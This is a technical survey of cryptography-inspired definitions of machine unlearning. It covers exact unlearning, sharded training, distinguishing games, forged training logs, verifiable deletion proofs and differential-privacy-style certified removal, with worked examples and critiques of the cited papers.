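# Formal definitions of machine unlearning based on cryptographic security notions

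## What a definition of forgetting has to specify

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects some of its training data. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without that data. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most research looks for a faster procedure whose result is as good as a retrained model, but "as good as" is hard to define. Many researchers have turned to cryptography, where practitioners have spent decades stating exactly what an attacker must be unable to find out. The resulting definitions fall into three families.

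The original motive was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her", and California has a similar law. But Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that the law does not define precisely what deletion means.

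### Why deleting the record is not enough

A database stores each record in its own place, and deleting a record means finding that place and clearing it, but even this can leave traces. Garg and colleagues observe that if a server stores files next to one another in memory, the gap after a deletion may reveal the size of the missing file and sometimes its owner.

A neural network does not store each record in a place that can be cleared. Training starts from random parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's behaviour) and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training examples. Each example shifts many parameters a little, and each adjustment builds on the earlier ones. Erasing the record from the training database afterwards leaves the parameters unchanged. Attackers can still extract information about users from the trained model, which Xu,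 Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, give as the basic reason for the field. Erasing data also leaves unchanged other things that organisations have made from it, such as published statistics and automated decisions, which is why Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, find it hard to say what "erasure" covers.

How much a single example matters varies enormously. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed. For an example x with label y, it is

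Pr[a model trained on all the data answers y] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except x answers y].

Their example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". Suppose 90% of models trained with the picture answer "chair", but only 1% of models trained without it do. The score is the difference, 0.89, which means the answer depends almost entirely on having trained on that picture. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat photo among thousands of others, both probabilities might be 99%, giving a score of zero.

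A definition of forgetting has to specify whether the aim is to undo the effect of particular training examples or to remove an ability. Suppose a developer wants to undo the effect of one ordinary photo of a cat. A model that never trained on the photo would still recognise the cat, because it has learned about cats from other pictures, so a correct answer after unlearning is no sign of failure. If the aim is to remove an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a correct answer means unlearning has failed. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for both aims and have often judged methods for one by the standards of the other.

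### Notation, and retraining as the reference

Let D be the training dataset. The forget set F is the part of D to remove, and the retain set R is the rest, D without F. A learning algorithm A turns a dataset into a model, and an unlearning algorithm U turns a trained model and a forget set into an updated model. (Many versions of U may also read D.) This gives three models to keep apart:

- the original model, A(D);
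- the unlearned model, U(A(D), F);
- the retrained model, A(R).

The retrained model is the usual reference because F played no part in making it. It would have the same abilities if the people behind F had never contributed. For some learning algorithms, U can produce this model with very little computation. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples and labels a new item by looking at the closest ones. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) note in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* that deleting the examples in F therefore yields exactly the retrained model. Neural networks have no such shortcut. Retraining them takes a lot of computation, and sometimes the developer cannot do it at all. In federated learning, for example, the training data stays with its owners, so there may be no central copy of R to train on.

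A is normally random, since training begins from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same R end with different parameters. "The same as the retrained model" therefore has to mean that U produces each possible model about as often as retraining would. This is a claim about two probability distributions, so comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model cannot verify it.

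Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, dispute that retraining is the right target, at least when the purpose is privacy. They object that it specifies what the outputs are, while a privacy definition has to limit what the outputs reveal. Outputs that match retraining can still reveal a great deal once an attacker sees more than one of them.

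### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographers often state security as a game. In Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, the players are an adversary and a benign party called the challenger. For encryption the game goes like this. The adversary picks two messages. The challenger flips a coin to get a hidden bit b, encrypts one message or the other accordingly, and hands over the result. The adversary then outputs a guess b′. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the adversary's advantage is the distance from that mark:

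advantage = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

An adversary who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The hidden bit can stand for any two situations that should look alike, so the same method works for models as well as messages. Security requires that every adversary of the permitted kind has a tiny advantage, so a single attack that reliably works refutes a claim of security, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are.

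"Tiny" has a technical meaning here. A cryptographic scheme comes with a security parameter λ, for instance the length of a key, which its designer can raise. A function μ is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial:

for every positive polynomial p, μ(λ) < 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough.

The function 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ³ is not. At λ = 128, they are about 3 × 10^−39 and 5 × 10^−7, respectively. A trained network of fixed size has no key length to increase, so anyone who applies this standard to unlearning has to say what λ controls.

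Two distributions X and Y are indistinguishable if no permitted adversary can tell a sample of one from a sample of the other with more than negligible advantage. Statistical indistinguishability permits adversaries with unlimited computing power. It holds when the statistical distance between X and Y is negligible, and the lecture slides *Indistinguishability and Semantic Security* (2009) give the formula for that distance:

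½ · Σ |Pr[X = x] − Pr[Y = x]|, summed over all outcomes x.

Computational indistinguishability permits only adversaries whose running time stays within some polynomial in λ. As Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, writes it, every such test T, which outputs 0 or 1, must satisfy

|Pr[T(X) = 1] − Pr[T(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(λ)

for some negligible μ. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows how far apart the two notions are. If it stretches 128 bits into 1,000, at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings can ever come out. An adversary with unlimited time tries every seed and sees whether the string turns up. For a good generator, no known method does this in any practical amount of time.

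A third way to measure closeness comes from differential privacy, a standard for data analysis under which no single record can change the output by much. Distributions P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event that has probability 0.20 under one distribution has probability at most about 0.22 under the other. With ε = 1, the bound rises to about 0.54. In the game, an adversary who must say which of the two distributions a sample came from can be right at most 52.5% of the time when ε = 0.1, and 73% when ε = 1. These margins are fixed and far from negligible, and whoever picks ε must judge whether they are acceptable. Setting ε to zero reduces the condition to an upper bound of δ on statistical distance.

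The remaining tool is the simulator. It answers a difficulty that Lindell describes: "the attacker learns nothing" is surprisingly hard to write down, because the attacker may know things already (that the secret message is in English, for example) and no encryption can undo that. A simulator is an algorithm that works without the protected data and still produces something that the attacker cannot tell from the real thing:

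Sim(what the attacker is allowed to know) ≈ what the attacker actually sees.

If a simulator exists, the attacker could have run it alone and gained nothing from the real interaction. For encryption, the simulator gives the attacker an encryption of zeros. Cryptographers distinguish the real world, where the interaction took place, from an ideal world, which is safe by construction. The strength of the definition depends mostly on the simulator's input, since any information the simulator receives counts as permitted leakage. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that if the input is the entire dataset, simulation is trivial and any algorithm satisfies the definition.

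Evaluations of unlearning rely heavily on membership inference, in which an attacker with access to a trained model guesses whether a given example was in its training data. Models often make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so the attacker can guess better than chance.

### Five questions for any definition

Two definitions can use the same formula and still give very different guarantees, because the formula doesn't specify who the attacker is or what they can use. The answers to five questions show how the definitions differ.

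1. Who chooses the data and the deletions? Some definitions cover only requests fixed in advance; others let the attacker pick the training data, the forget set or both. Requests may also depend on what the service has already published. In an example from the 2026 paper by Cohen and colleagues, someone reads Alice's post on a public bulletin board, then has Alice and Bob deleted if the post mentions Bob, and Alice and Charlie if it does not. The list of deletions now preserves a fact about a post that is gone.

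2. What access does the attacker have? A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker holds the parameters. Anyone with the parameters can compute the answer to any query, so a white-box guarantee also covers black-box attackers. It covers fine-tuning too (training the model further on new data), since that is one more computation on the parameters. A black-box guarantee need not cover either. Some companies let customers fine-tune models that they cannot download, which puts those customers somewhere in between.

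3. Which snapshots does the attacker hold? A snapshot is a version of the model that the attacker has seen or kept. People who downloaded a model last month still have the original after the developer deletes something from it. Even a single deletion, Kaplan and colleagues stress, exposes the system's state both before and after. A guarantee about the unlearned model taken alone does not extend to the pair.

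4. How much computation does the attacker have? With no limit, the definition needs a statistical notion of closeness. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time may let more unlearning methods qualify, though proofs of this kind usually rest on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

5. Whose honesty does the definition assume? Usually the service's. Garg and colleagues have in mind a company that sincerely wants to comply and needs to know whether its procedures work. They do not try to give users proof of deletion, since a dishonest company could always keep a secret copy. Cryptographers also study "semi-honest" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

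Brimhall and colleagues assume a very strong attacker, who picks the training data and the forget set, has the original model, and knows the unlearning algorithm. Only the attacker's computing time is limited. They concede that a real attacker may have much less, but argue that a method that withstands this attacker also withstands every weaker one. That is right, but a method that fails their test may still withstand an attacker who can only send queries.

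### A test case: the published sum

A definition of forgetting can be tested on a system without a neural network. In an example from the 2026 paper by Cohen and colleagues, a service collects one number from each user and publishes the exact sum. Suppose the numbers are salaries in thousands of euros, and Alice earns 52, Bob 41, Carol 38, Dan 67 and Erin 29. The service publishes 227, and then Alice asks to be deleted.

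In the notation above, D holds the five salaries, F holds Alice's 52, and R holds the other four. The learning algorithm A is addition, and the "model" is the total. Addition involves no randomness, so retraining on R always gives 175. The unlearning algorithm U gets the same result with one subtraction, 227 − 52, which saves little work with five users but a lot with ten million. The service replaces the old total on its website with the new one, but anyone who wrote down the old total still has it.

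## Indistinguishability from a retrained model

The strictest definition takes the retrained model as its target and tolerates no difference from it. An unlearning algorithm U is exact if, for every dataset D and forget set F,

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(R).

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as follows: training on D and then unlearning F must give the same distribution of models as training on R. If training on R produces a particular model 3% of the time, then training on D and unlearning F must also produce it 3% of the time. U may retrain from scratch or take any shortcut that gives the same distribution. Attackers who see only the unlearned model, even with white-box access and unlimited computing power, can learn nothing about F from it that they could not have learned from a retrained model.

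The published sum meets this definition because subtraction and retraining both give 175. The nearest-neighbours classifier also meets it. Neither system uses randomness, so "same distribution" here means "same output".

### Sharded training

Neural networks need more preparation. Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The provider splits the training data into separate shards and independently trains one network on each. The networks answer queries by majority vote. Each example influences only one network, so after a deletion request the provider retrains only that network, without the example.

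Slicing further reduces retraining. The provider divides each shard into slices and trains in stages, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving the parameters before adding each slice. After a deletion, the provider resumes training from the parameters saved just before it added the slice containing the deleted example.

The main experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each, so deleting one example affects only one of the 20 shards. Training that shard through all its stages processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 slices in total, but if the example is in the last slice, the provider only has to repeat the final stage, which processes 50. In this best case, unlearning is 20 × 25.5 = 510 times as fast as retraining all the shards.

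The measured gains were far smaller, partly because requests processed together land in different shards. Eight random deletions hit about seven of the 20 shards on average. Unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for 8 deletions from Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of image, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each network had too few examples of each category to learn from. Starting from pretrained networks cut this drop to about two points.

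To see why SISA is exact, suppose the deleted example was in shard 3. The other 19 networks were never trained on it, and the provider has retrained the network for shard 3 without it. Running SISA on R from the start would give 20 networks trained in the same way on the same data, as long as the provider assigns each example to a shard independently of the others. Otherwise, the deletion could change which shards the other examples would have gone to. The definition compares the unlearned model with the result of running SISA on R, not with one large network trained on R. Sharding lowers the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models equally, so the definition does not measure that loss.

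SISA's random sharding spreads each class of images over every shard, so the provider has to retrain every network to delete a class. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proposes dividing the data into structured subsets to limit retraining to fewer networks.

SISA's guarantee depends on changing how the provider trains. A provider who already has an ordinary network would prefer a U that works on any model, however it was trained. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) contains a proof that no U with such a general guarantee can beat retraining, under any notion of indistinguishability. To see why, suppose a learning algorithm trains normally on R but returns a blank network on D. U must still produce the normal model, and the blank network doesn't help, so U has to do the training itself. Some published methods have security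 proofs that ignore the training algorithm, but those proofs don't guarantee that the model stays accurate.

Training history also matters in practice, because developers now often train models in several stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that when models went through identical stages in different orders, their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% after unlearning. These unlearning methods use only gradients computed on the forget set (a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters). They therefore have no information about the order of the stages and cannot match the retrained model in every case.

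### The computational unlearning game

Exact unlearning constrains the unlearned model considered alone. In May 2025, Brimhall and colleagues set a harder test, a white-box game in which the adversary also has the original model.

1. The challenger tells the adversary which learning algorithm A and unlearning algorithm U it will use.
2. The adversary picks the training data D.
3. The challenger trains the original model A(D) and hands it over.
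4. The adversary picks the forget set F.
5. The challenger computes the unlearned model U(A(D), F). It also trains a retrained model A(R), starting from fresh random parameters.
6. The challenger flips a coin to get a hidden bit b and hands over both models, in an order that depends on b.
7. The adversary guesses which is which.

U achieves "computational unlearning" if no polynomial-time adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. In the black-box version, the adversary can only query the two models in step 6. It still receives the full original model at step 3, so it has more access than an ordinary customer. A much weaker game appears in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), where the adversary sees only the output of a single model and never has its weights.

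The word "negligible" adds little here, because the security parameter λ is only an input to the routine that picks the starting parameters, and raising it does not make a given network's two versions harder to tell apart. For a real network, the test is whether anyone can win the game noticeably more than half the time.

The hidden bit in this game represents which procedure produced which model, whereas in the encryption game it represents the content of the message. The adversary chose F and so already knows it. If no adversary can win, the unlearned model holds no more usable information about F than a retrained one. But an adversary who wins may have learned only that someone ran an unlearning algorithm, and nothing about the data.

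Brimhall and colleagues add side conditions to exclude trivial solutions. Their example is a U that discards the model and returns an untrained one. The game already excludes this, because telling an untrained network from a trained one is easy (unless A produces useless models as well). The trivial solution that does pass is full retraining. If U runs A on R with fresh randomness, the two models are independent draws from one distribution and every adversary is right exactly half the time. A condition on cost should rule that out by requiring U to be cheaper than retraining. The paper prints the inequality the other way round:

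cost(A(R)) < cost(U(A(D), F)).

Read literally, this allows only methods that require more computation than retraining. It is presumably a misprint, since the paper elsewhere describes the goal as avoiding the computation that retraining requires.

### Why both algorithms need randomness

Suppose training is random but U is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The adversary holds A(D), F and the description of U, so it runs U itself and gets the unlearned model exactly. Then it checks which of the challenger's two models is identical to its own copy. This fails only if retraining happened to produce the very same model, in which case the adversary flips a coin. Let p be the probability of the single most likely outcome of A(R). Then

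Pr[adversary wins] ≥ 1 − p/2.

If retraining could produce just two models, each half the time, the adversary would win at least 75% of the time. Retraining a neural network has so many possible outcomes that p is practically zero, and the adversary wins almost always. Brimhall and colleagues ignore the coin flip and state the bound as 1 − p. Their bound is better than guessing only when p is below one half, but the conclusion is the same. In the black-box game, the adversary compares answers instead of parameters, which works as long as the retrained model answers some of its queries differently.

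If training is deterministic, the adversary can compute A(R) itself and compare it with the two models. If only one matches, the other is the unlearned model. So U must return exactly A(R), except perhaps with negligible probability, which Brimhall and colleagues call perfect unlearning. Nearest neighbours and the published sum both meet this standard. If the service instead answered Alice's request with 175 plus a little random noise, an adversary shown 175 and 176.3 would know that 176.3 came from a deletion. Noise could help only if the service also added it to the totals it computes from scratch.

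A method can therefore pass in two ways. Either it reproduces the retrained model exactly, or training and unlearning are both random.

### Why sharded training fails the game

SISA is exact, but an adversary who has the original model can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. With the same 20 shards and F in shard 3, the unlearned model keeps 19 of the original 20 networks unchanged. All 20 networks in the retrained model start from fresh random initializations, so none match the originals. The adversary can therefore tell the two models apart practically every time by comparing parameters. Queries would probably be enough too, since 19 of the unlearned model's 20 votes come from the same networks as before, and it will tend to agree with the original more often than a retrained model would.

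The unlearned model fails even though it retains nothing of F. Exact unlearning compares U(A(D), F) with A(R). The game compares two pairs,

(A(D), U(A(D), F)) and (A(D), A′(R)),

where A′(R) is an independent training run. SISA gives the unlearned model the right distribution but leaves it too similar to the original. If the challenger reused the random seeds of the original run when it retrained, the 19 networks would match in both models, and SISA could pass.

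Any method that saves work by keeping randomly generated parts of the original model has the same difficulty, because the adversary can recognise those parts. Brimhall and colleagues did not study exact methods, and they leave open the problem of building a general method that passes their game and still yields a useful model. How much a failure matters depends on who has the original model, since nobody outside can make the comparison if the provider never released it.

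### Four methods put to the test

Brimhall and colleagues also played the game against existing methods. They used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The four methods were:

- amnesiac unlearning, which tries to reverse the updates from every batch that contained part of F;
- selective synaptic dampening, which finds the parameters that matter most for F and shrinks them;
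- bad-teacher unlearning, which trains the model to behave on F like a randomly initialised network;
- certified deep unlearning, which comes with a bound in the style of differential privacy.

The adversary used two scores that it can compute from the models' outputs. The first was a membership inference score, which designers of unlearning methods often push as low as possible. As a result, the unlearned model scored lower on F than a model never trained on F, except when selective synaptic dampening was used to forget more than 30 images. The second score measured how far a model's predictions on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten images diverged from the original model's predictions. Unlearned models tended to stay much closer to the original than retrained models did.

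In 128 trials with random forget sets, the adversary won more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and more often as the sets grew. A 60% success rate over 128 trials has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the weakest results only narrowly rule out guessing. When F was all 5,000 images in one of the ten classes, the adversary won every time.

It also won every time against certified deep unlearning with 1,000 forgotten images, at each power-of-ten noise level from 0.00001 to 0.1. The test included no noise levels between 0.001 and 0.01, where the divergence scores of the unlearned and retrained models should cross. Near that point the score would be much less useful. Brimhall and colleagues leave that range to future work.

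The paper classifies every method except bad-teacher unlearning as deterministic, which would mean that the other three could never pass. This classification is doubtful for certified deep unlearning. In the paper's experiment, the noise level affects the scores of the unlearned model but not those of the retrained one, which suggests that the randomness enters during unlearning. If so, the experiment would be the only evidence against that method. The paper also considers adding differentially private noise to a model's answers, and proves that making the advantage negligible this way leaves the model about as useful as an untrained one.

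These attacks show that unlearned models can be distinguished from retrained ones for the methods and settings the attacks succeed against, on one network and one dataset. Computing the divergence score requires the original model, so an attacker who never had that model could not use the score.

### Forged training records

The definitions above compare what two algorithms tend to produce, but someone who has asked for a deletion usually wants to check a single model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no such check can work, because training with or without a given example can produce the same parameters.

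Their argument starts from the way training proceeds. At each step the provider takes a minibatch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average:

new parameters = old parameters − η · (average gradient over the minibatch),

where η sets the size of the step. Only the average matters, so a different minibatch with nearly the same average produces nearly the same step.

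A dishonest provider can exploit this by forging its training log, which lists every intermediate version of the model together with the minibatch that led to the next one. Wherever Alice's photo appears in a minibatch, the provider replaces that minibatch in the log with one that lacks the photo and gives almost the same update. The model does not change, but the log now supports the claim that the model was never trained on Alice's photo.

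Large minibatches make this easier. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b independent examples has variance σ²/b, and

Pr[the average is at least ε away from its mean] ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and b = 1,000, the right-hand side is 10%. Two independent minibatches are then both within 0.01 of the mean, and so within 0.02 of each other, at least 81% of the time. This probability approaches one as b grows. Thudi and colleagues extend this from single steps to complete logs and prove that, with large enough minibatches, one can forge a dataset's log using another dataset that shares no examples with it.

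In an experiment on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, a forging attack drew random minibatches without the example in question and kept the one whose update was closest to the recorded update. With minibatches of 1,000 examples, the parameters after the forged step differed from the recorded ones by only about 10^−6.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm. Any definition that counts a model as unlearned when its parameters are close to those of some retrained model therefore fails, because the provider could satisfy it by doing nothing. The objection is weaker against exact unlearning and the computational unlearning game, which both fix A in advance and compare probability distributions. A provider who leaves the model unchanged fails the game immediately. Thudi and colleagues argue that a forger could match the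 distributions too, but only by changing how training selects its minibatches, and that changes A.

The position paper *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues from forging that indistinguishability from retraining should be abandoned, even in its exact form, and that models should be judged by their outputs. Forging alone does not justify this, because it undermines a way of checking the definition rather than the definition itself. The paper's stronger argument is that an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures still produced recognisable images of SpongeBob, who was absent from its training data. If the aim is to keep something out of a model's output, even a retrained model may fail to do so.

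### Can a checker detect the forgery?

Recomputing a training step does not give exactly the recorded parameters on every machine, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and round differently. A checker therefore has to allow some error, and a forgery succeeds if its error stays within that allowance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the error from forgery with the rounding error from honest recomputation. When an attack replaced an entire minibatch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times as large at a third, coarser level. Replacing one example in a large minibatch produced a smaller error that sometimes came close to the honest error, but not consistently throughout training, and a forger has to succeed at every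 step where the example appears.

They also found that forging is easiest when the model already fits an example well, because training on it then barely changes the parameters. A cat photo labelled "chair" would change them a lot until the model memorised it. The examples whose deletion matters most may therefore be the hardest to forge.

Setting the allowance is still hard. For the digit-reading network, the honest error was about 10^−8 when training and checking used the same processor model, but it could reach 10^−6 when they used different processor models. A checker who allows only 10^−8 may therefore reject an honest provider who used other hardware, while an allowance of 10^−6 is about the error that Thudi and colleagues reported for their best forgeries.

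Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question through geometry. They ask how much of the space of possible data points could stand in for a given example, with a gradient that matches to within ε. Under some smoothness assumptions, this volume shrinks like

ε^((d−r)/2),

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the point hardly affects the gradient. For linear regression r is 2, so with d = 10 and ε = 0.01 the volume is on the order of 10^−8. Natural data will almost never contain such a point by chance. A forger would have to construct unusual ones, and a statistical test on the claimed training data might expose them. This makes forgeries detectable in principle, though Dixit and colleagues did not build a detector.

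### Making the provider prove what it did

Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning assumes that the provider is honest. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) assume that the server is malicious and may skip the unlearning to save money or keep a better model. Because inspecting the model cannot show whether the server did the unlearning, they require the server to prove that it ran an agreed procedure.

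The proofs are SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. The server also publishes hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible, so a published hash commits the server to whatever it hashed. The protocol works like this:

1. The server and users agree on A and U. The server commits to its starting model, an empty list of training records and an empty list of deleted records.
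2. When users contribute data, the server trains on it and publishes new commitments. It proves that the new model came from the agreed training algorithm and that none of the added records is on the deleted list.
3. When users ask for deletions, the server runs U, moves their records to the deleted list, and proves that it did both correctly.
4. Each user who asked for a deletion gets a further proof that their record is on the deleted list, and hence no longer on the training list.

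In the security game, the adversary plays the server and chooses all the data. It wins if all its proofs pass the users' checks but a record it proved deleted in one round is back in the training data in a later round. The definition requires an extractor, an algorithm that can recover the datasets behind any valid proofs, to establish which data the server used. The protocol is secure if every efficient adversary wins with probability negligible in λ. Here λ is the usual security parameter, which a designer can increase by choosing longer hashes.

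Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that their protocol is secure if the hash function and the SNARK are secure. The server can add records to the deleted list but cannot remove them, and each proof shows that no deleted record is in the training data. To bring a record back, the server would have to prove a false statement or find two inputs with the same hash.

Forging is also harder because the server commits to its training data before anyone requests a deletion, so it cannot swap in a different log afterwards. The agreed algorithm also determines the minibatches, so a forger cannot choose them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) models this threat as a game that the adversary wins by finding a minibatch of retained data whose update imitates that of a minibatch containing deleted data. It includes defences against two known forging attacks.

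In 2022, these proofs were slow even for small models. For linear regression on 100 examples with ten features each, the proof of training took about four and a half minutes. Proving the deletion of ten examples took almost five minutes with retraining and 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the proof of training took 24 minutes.

A valid proof shows that the server ran the unlearning algorithm U, but not that U removes the deleted data's influence. For instance, the framework accepts amnesiac unlearning, which reverses the updates from a deleted example but not the later updates they influenced. The protocol treats the training algorithm A and U as deterministic, with any random seed fixed in advance. If the adversary in the computational unlearning game knows this seed, only perfect unlearning, such as retraining with the same seed,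 can pass. Amnesiac unlearning generally fails the game in this case.

The server can also cheat outside the protocol. It could add Alice's photo again under an invented user's name, which Eisenhofer and colleagues note is hard to distinguish from an honest user happening to have the same photo. It could keep answering queries with the old model, unless it also has to prove which model produced each answer. It could also keep a private copy of the photo or the original model, because a proof about one computation doesn't show what else the server has stored.

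## Bounds in the style of differential privacy

Exact unlearning allows no difference between the unlearned and retrained models, and the computational unlearning game allows only a negligible one. Few methods that start from an ordinary trained model can meet either standard. Certified removal is more lenient and allows a difference up to a fixed bound, measured with the ε and δ of differential privacy.

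Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it as follows. U performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every dataset D, every example x in D and every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, x) is in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) is in T] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here R is D without x. In other words, the unlearned and retrained models must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

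The guarantee covers attackers who have the unlearned model's parameters, know D and x, and have unlimited computing power, but not attackers who also have the original model. The δ allows outright failure, since a U that returns the original model unchanged with probability δ and otherwise works perfectly still satisfies the definition. With δ = 10^−5, a service that handles 100,000 requests could fail completely on about one of them.

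Unlearned parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has a feature of its own. If an example was never in the training data, the weight on its feature is exactly zero. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.0001, anyone who sees it knows that the example was there. A small difference is harmless only if it is hidden, and certified removal usually hides it with random noise.

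### Four versions of the definition

Ginart, Guan and colleagues had published a definition a few months earlier in *Making AI Forget You* (2019). It requires exact unlearning of a single example, and they mention that a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained distributions would give an approximate version. U may read D and any extra information that A saved during training. Their main example is k-means clustering, which groups data points around central points. Their algorithm rounds each central point to a grid, so removing one data point usually leaves the rounded result unchanged. U checks whether the result would have changed, and retrains only if so.

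Neel and colleagues (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, handle each addition or deletion in a sequence with a few steps of gradient descent from the current model. They also distinguish what a service publishes from what it keeps, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains. The weaker version of their definition requires only the published model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. If the service publishes a noisy copy and keeps the precise parameters for the next update, this guarantee does not cover someone who breaks into the server. The stronger version covers everything the service keeps.

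Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, let U delete up to m examples at once but don't let it read D. It receives only the model, the forget set and some stored statistics S(D), which should not grow with the size of the dataset. They also change the reference. U's output must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from what U itself would return if A had trained on R and nobody had asked for a deletion:

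U(F, A(D), S(D)) ≈ U(∅, A(R), S(R)).

A therefore no longer has to be random. In the computational unlearning game, a deterministic A forces U to reproduce the retrained model exactly. Here U can add noise to its output in both cases, so an attacker can't detect the deletion from the noise. However, the certificate covers only models that have passed through U. If the service releases A(R) without noise, an attacker can tell it from an unlearned model.

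| Definition | Deletions covered | What U may read | Reference | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | One example at a time | D, the model and saved information | A(R) | Identical distributions |
| Guo and colleagues | One example, with extensions to batches | D and the model | A(R) | (ε, δ) |
| Neel and colleagues | A sequence of additions and deletions | D and the current model | A(R), after the publishing step | (ε, δ) |
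| Sekhari and colleagues | Up to m examples at once | The model, F and stored statistics | U's output on A(R) with an empty request | (ε, δ) |

An algorithm can satisfy such a definition after each deletion and still reveal a deleted record in its later outputs. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes one that does this with δ = 0.

How much U needs to store depends on the learning algorithm. To correct a mean, it needs only the number of examples. Suppose instead that the service from the salary example publishes the highest salary, Dan's 67. When Dan leaves, it should publish Alice's 52, but U cannot work out the second-highest salary from the number 67. More generally, different datasets can produce the same model and yet require very different models after the same deletion, so a U that receives only the model and F cannot be right for all of them. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*,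 Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove lower bounds on the resulting error, and on how much an algorithm must memorise about its training data to handle arbitrary requests. A model designed for unlearning without access to D may therefore have to retain more about D than an ordinary model does.

### Deletion under differential privacy

Differential privacy constrains only A. For any two datasets that differ in one record, A must produce (ε, δ)-indistinguishable distributions of trained models. When F holds one example, D and R differ in one record, so if A is differentially private, U can return the model unchanged and still achieve certified removal with the same ε and δ. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) applies the same argument to training spread over many computers with no central server.

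Certified removal does not imply differential privacy. A nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples, so it is not differentially private, but deleting an example from it satisfies certified removal with ε = 0. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a system that publishes its whole dataset can support exact deletion. Certified removal by itself guarantees no privacy to people who have not asked for their data to be deleted.

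Differential privacy has to hide every record in advance because A doesn't know who will leave, and this usually costs accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues measure the cost with the deletion capacity: the largest number of examples that U can delete, however an adversary picks them, while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For a dataset of n examples and a model with d parameters, they find that

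- methods that ignore which examples to delete, and rely on differential privacy alone, can delete about n/√d examples;
- their own method, which uses the examples in F, can delete at least about n/d^(1/4).

With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, the first kind of method can handle about 10,000 deletions and the second about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for the first kind. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves that, when deletions are chosen at random, the number a method can handle need not fall as the number of parameters grows.

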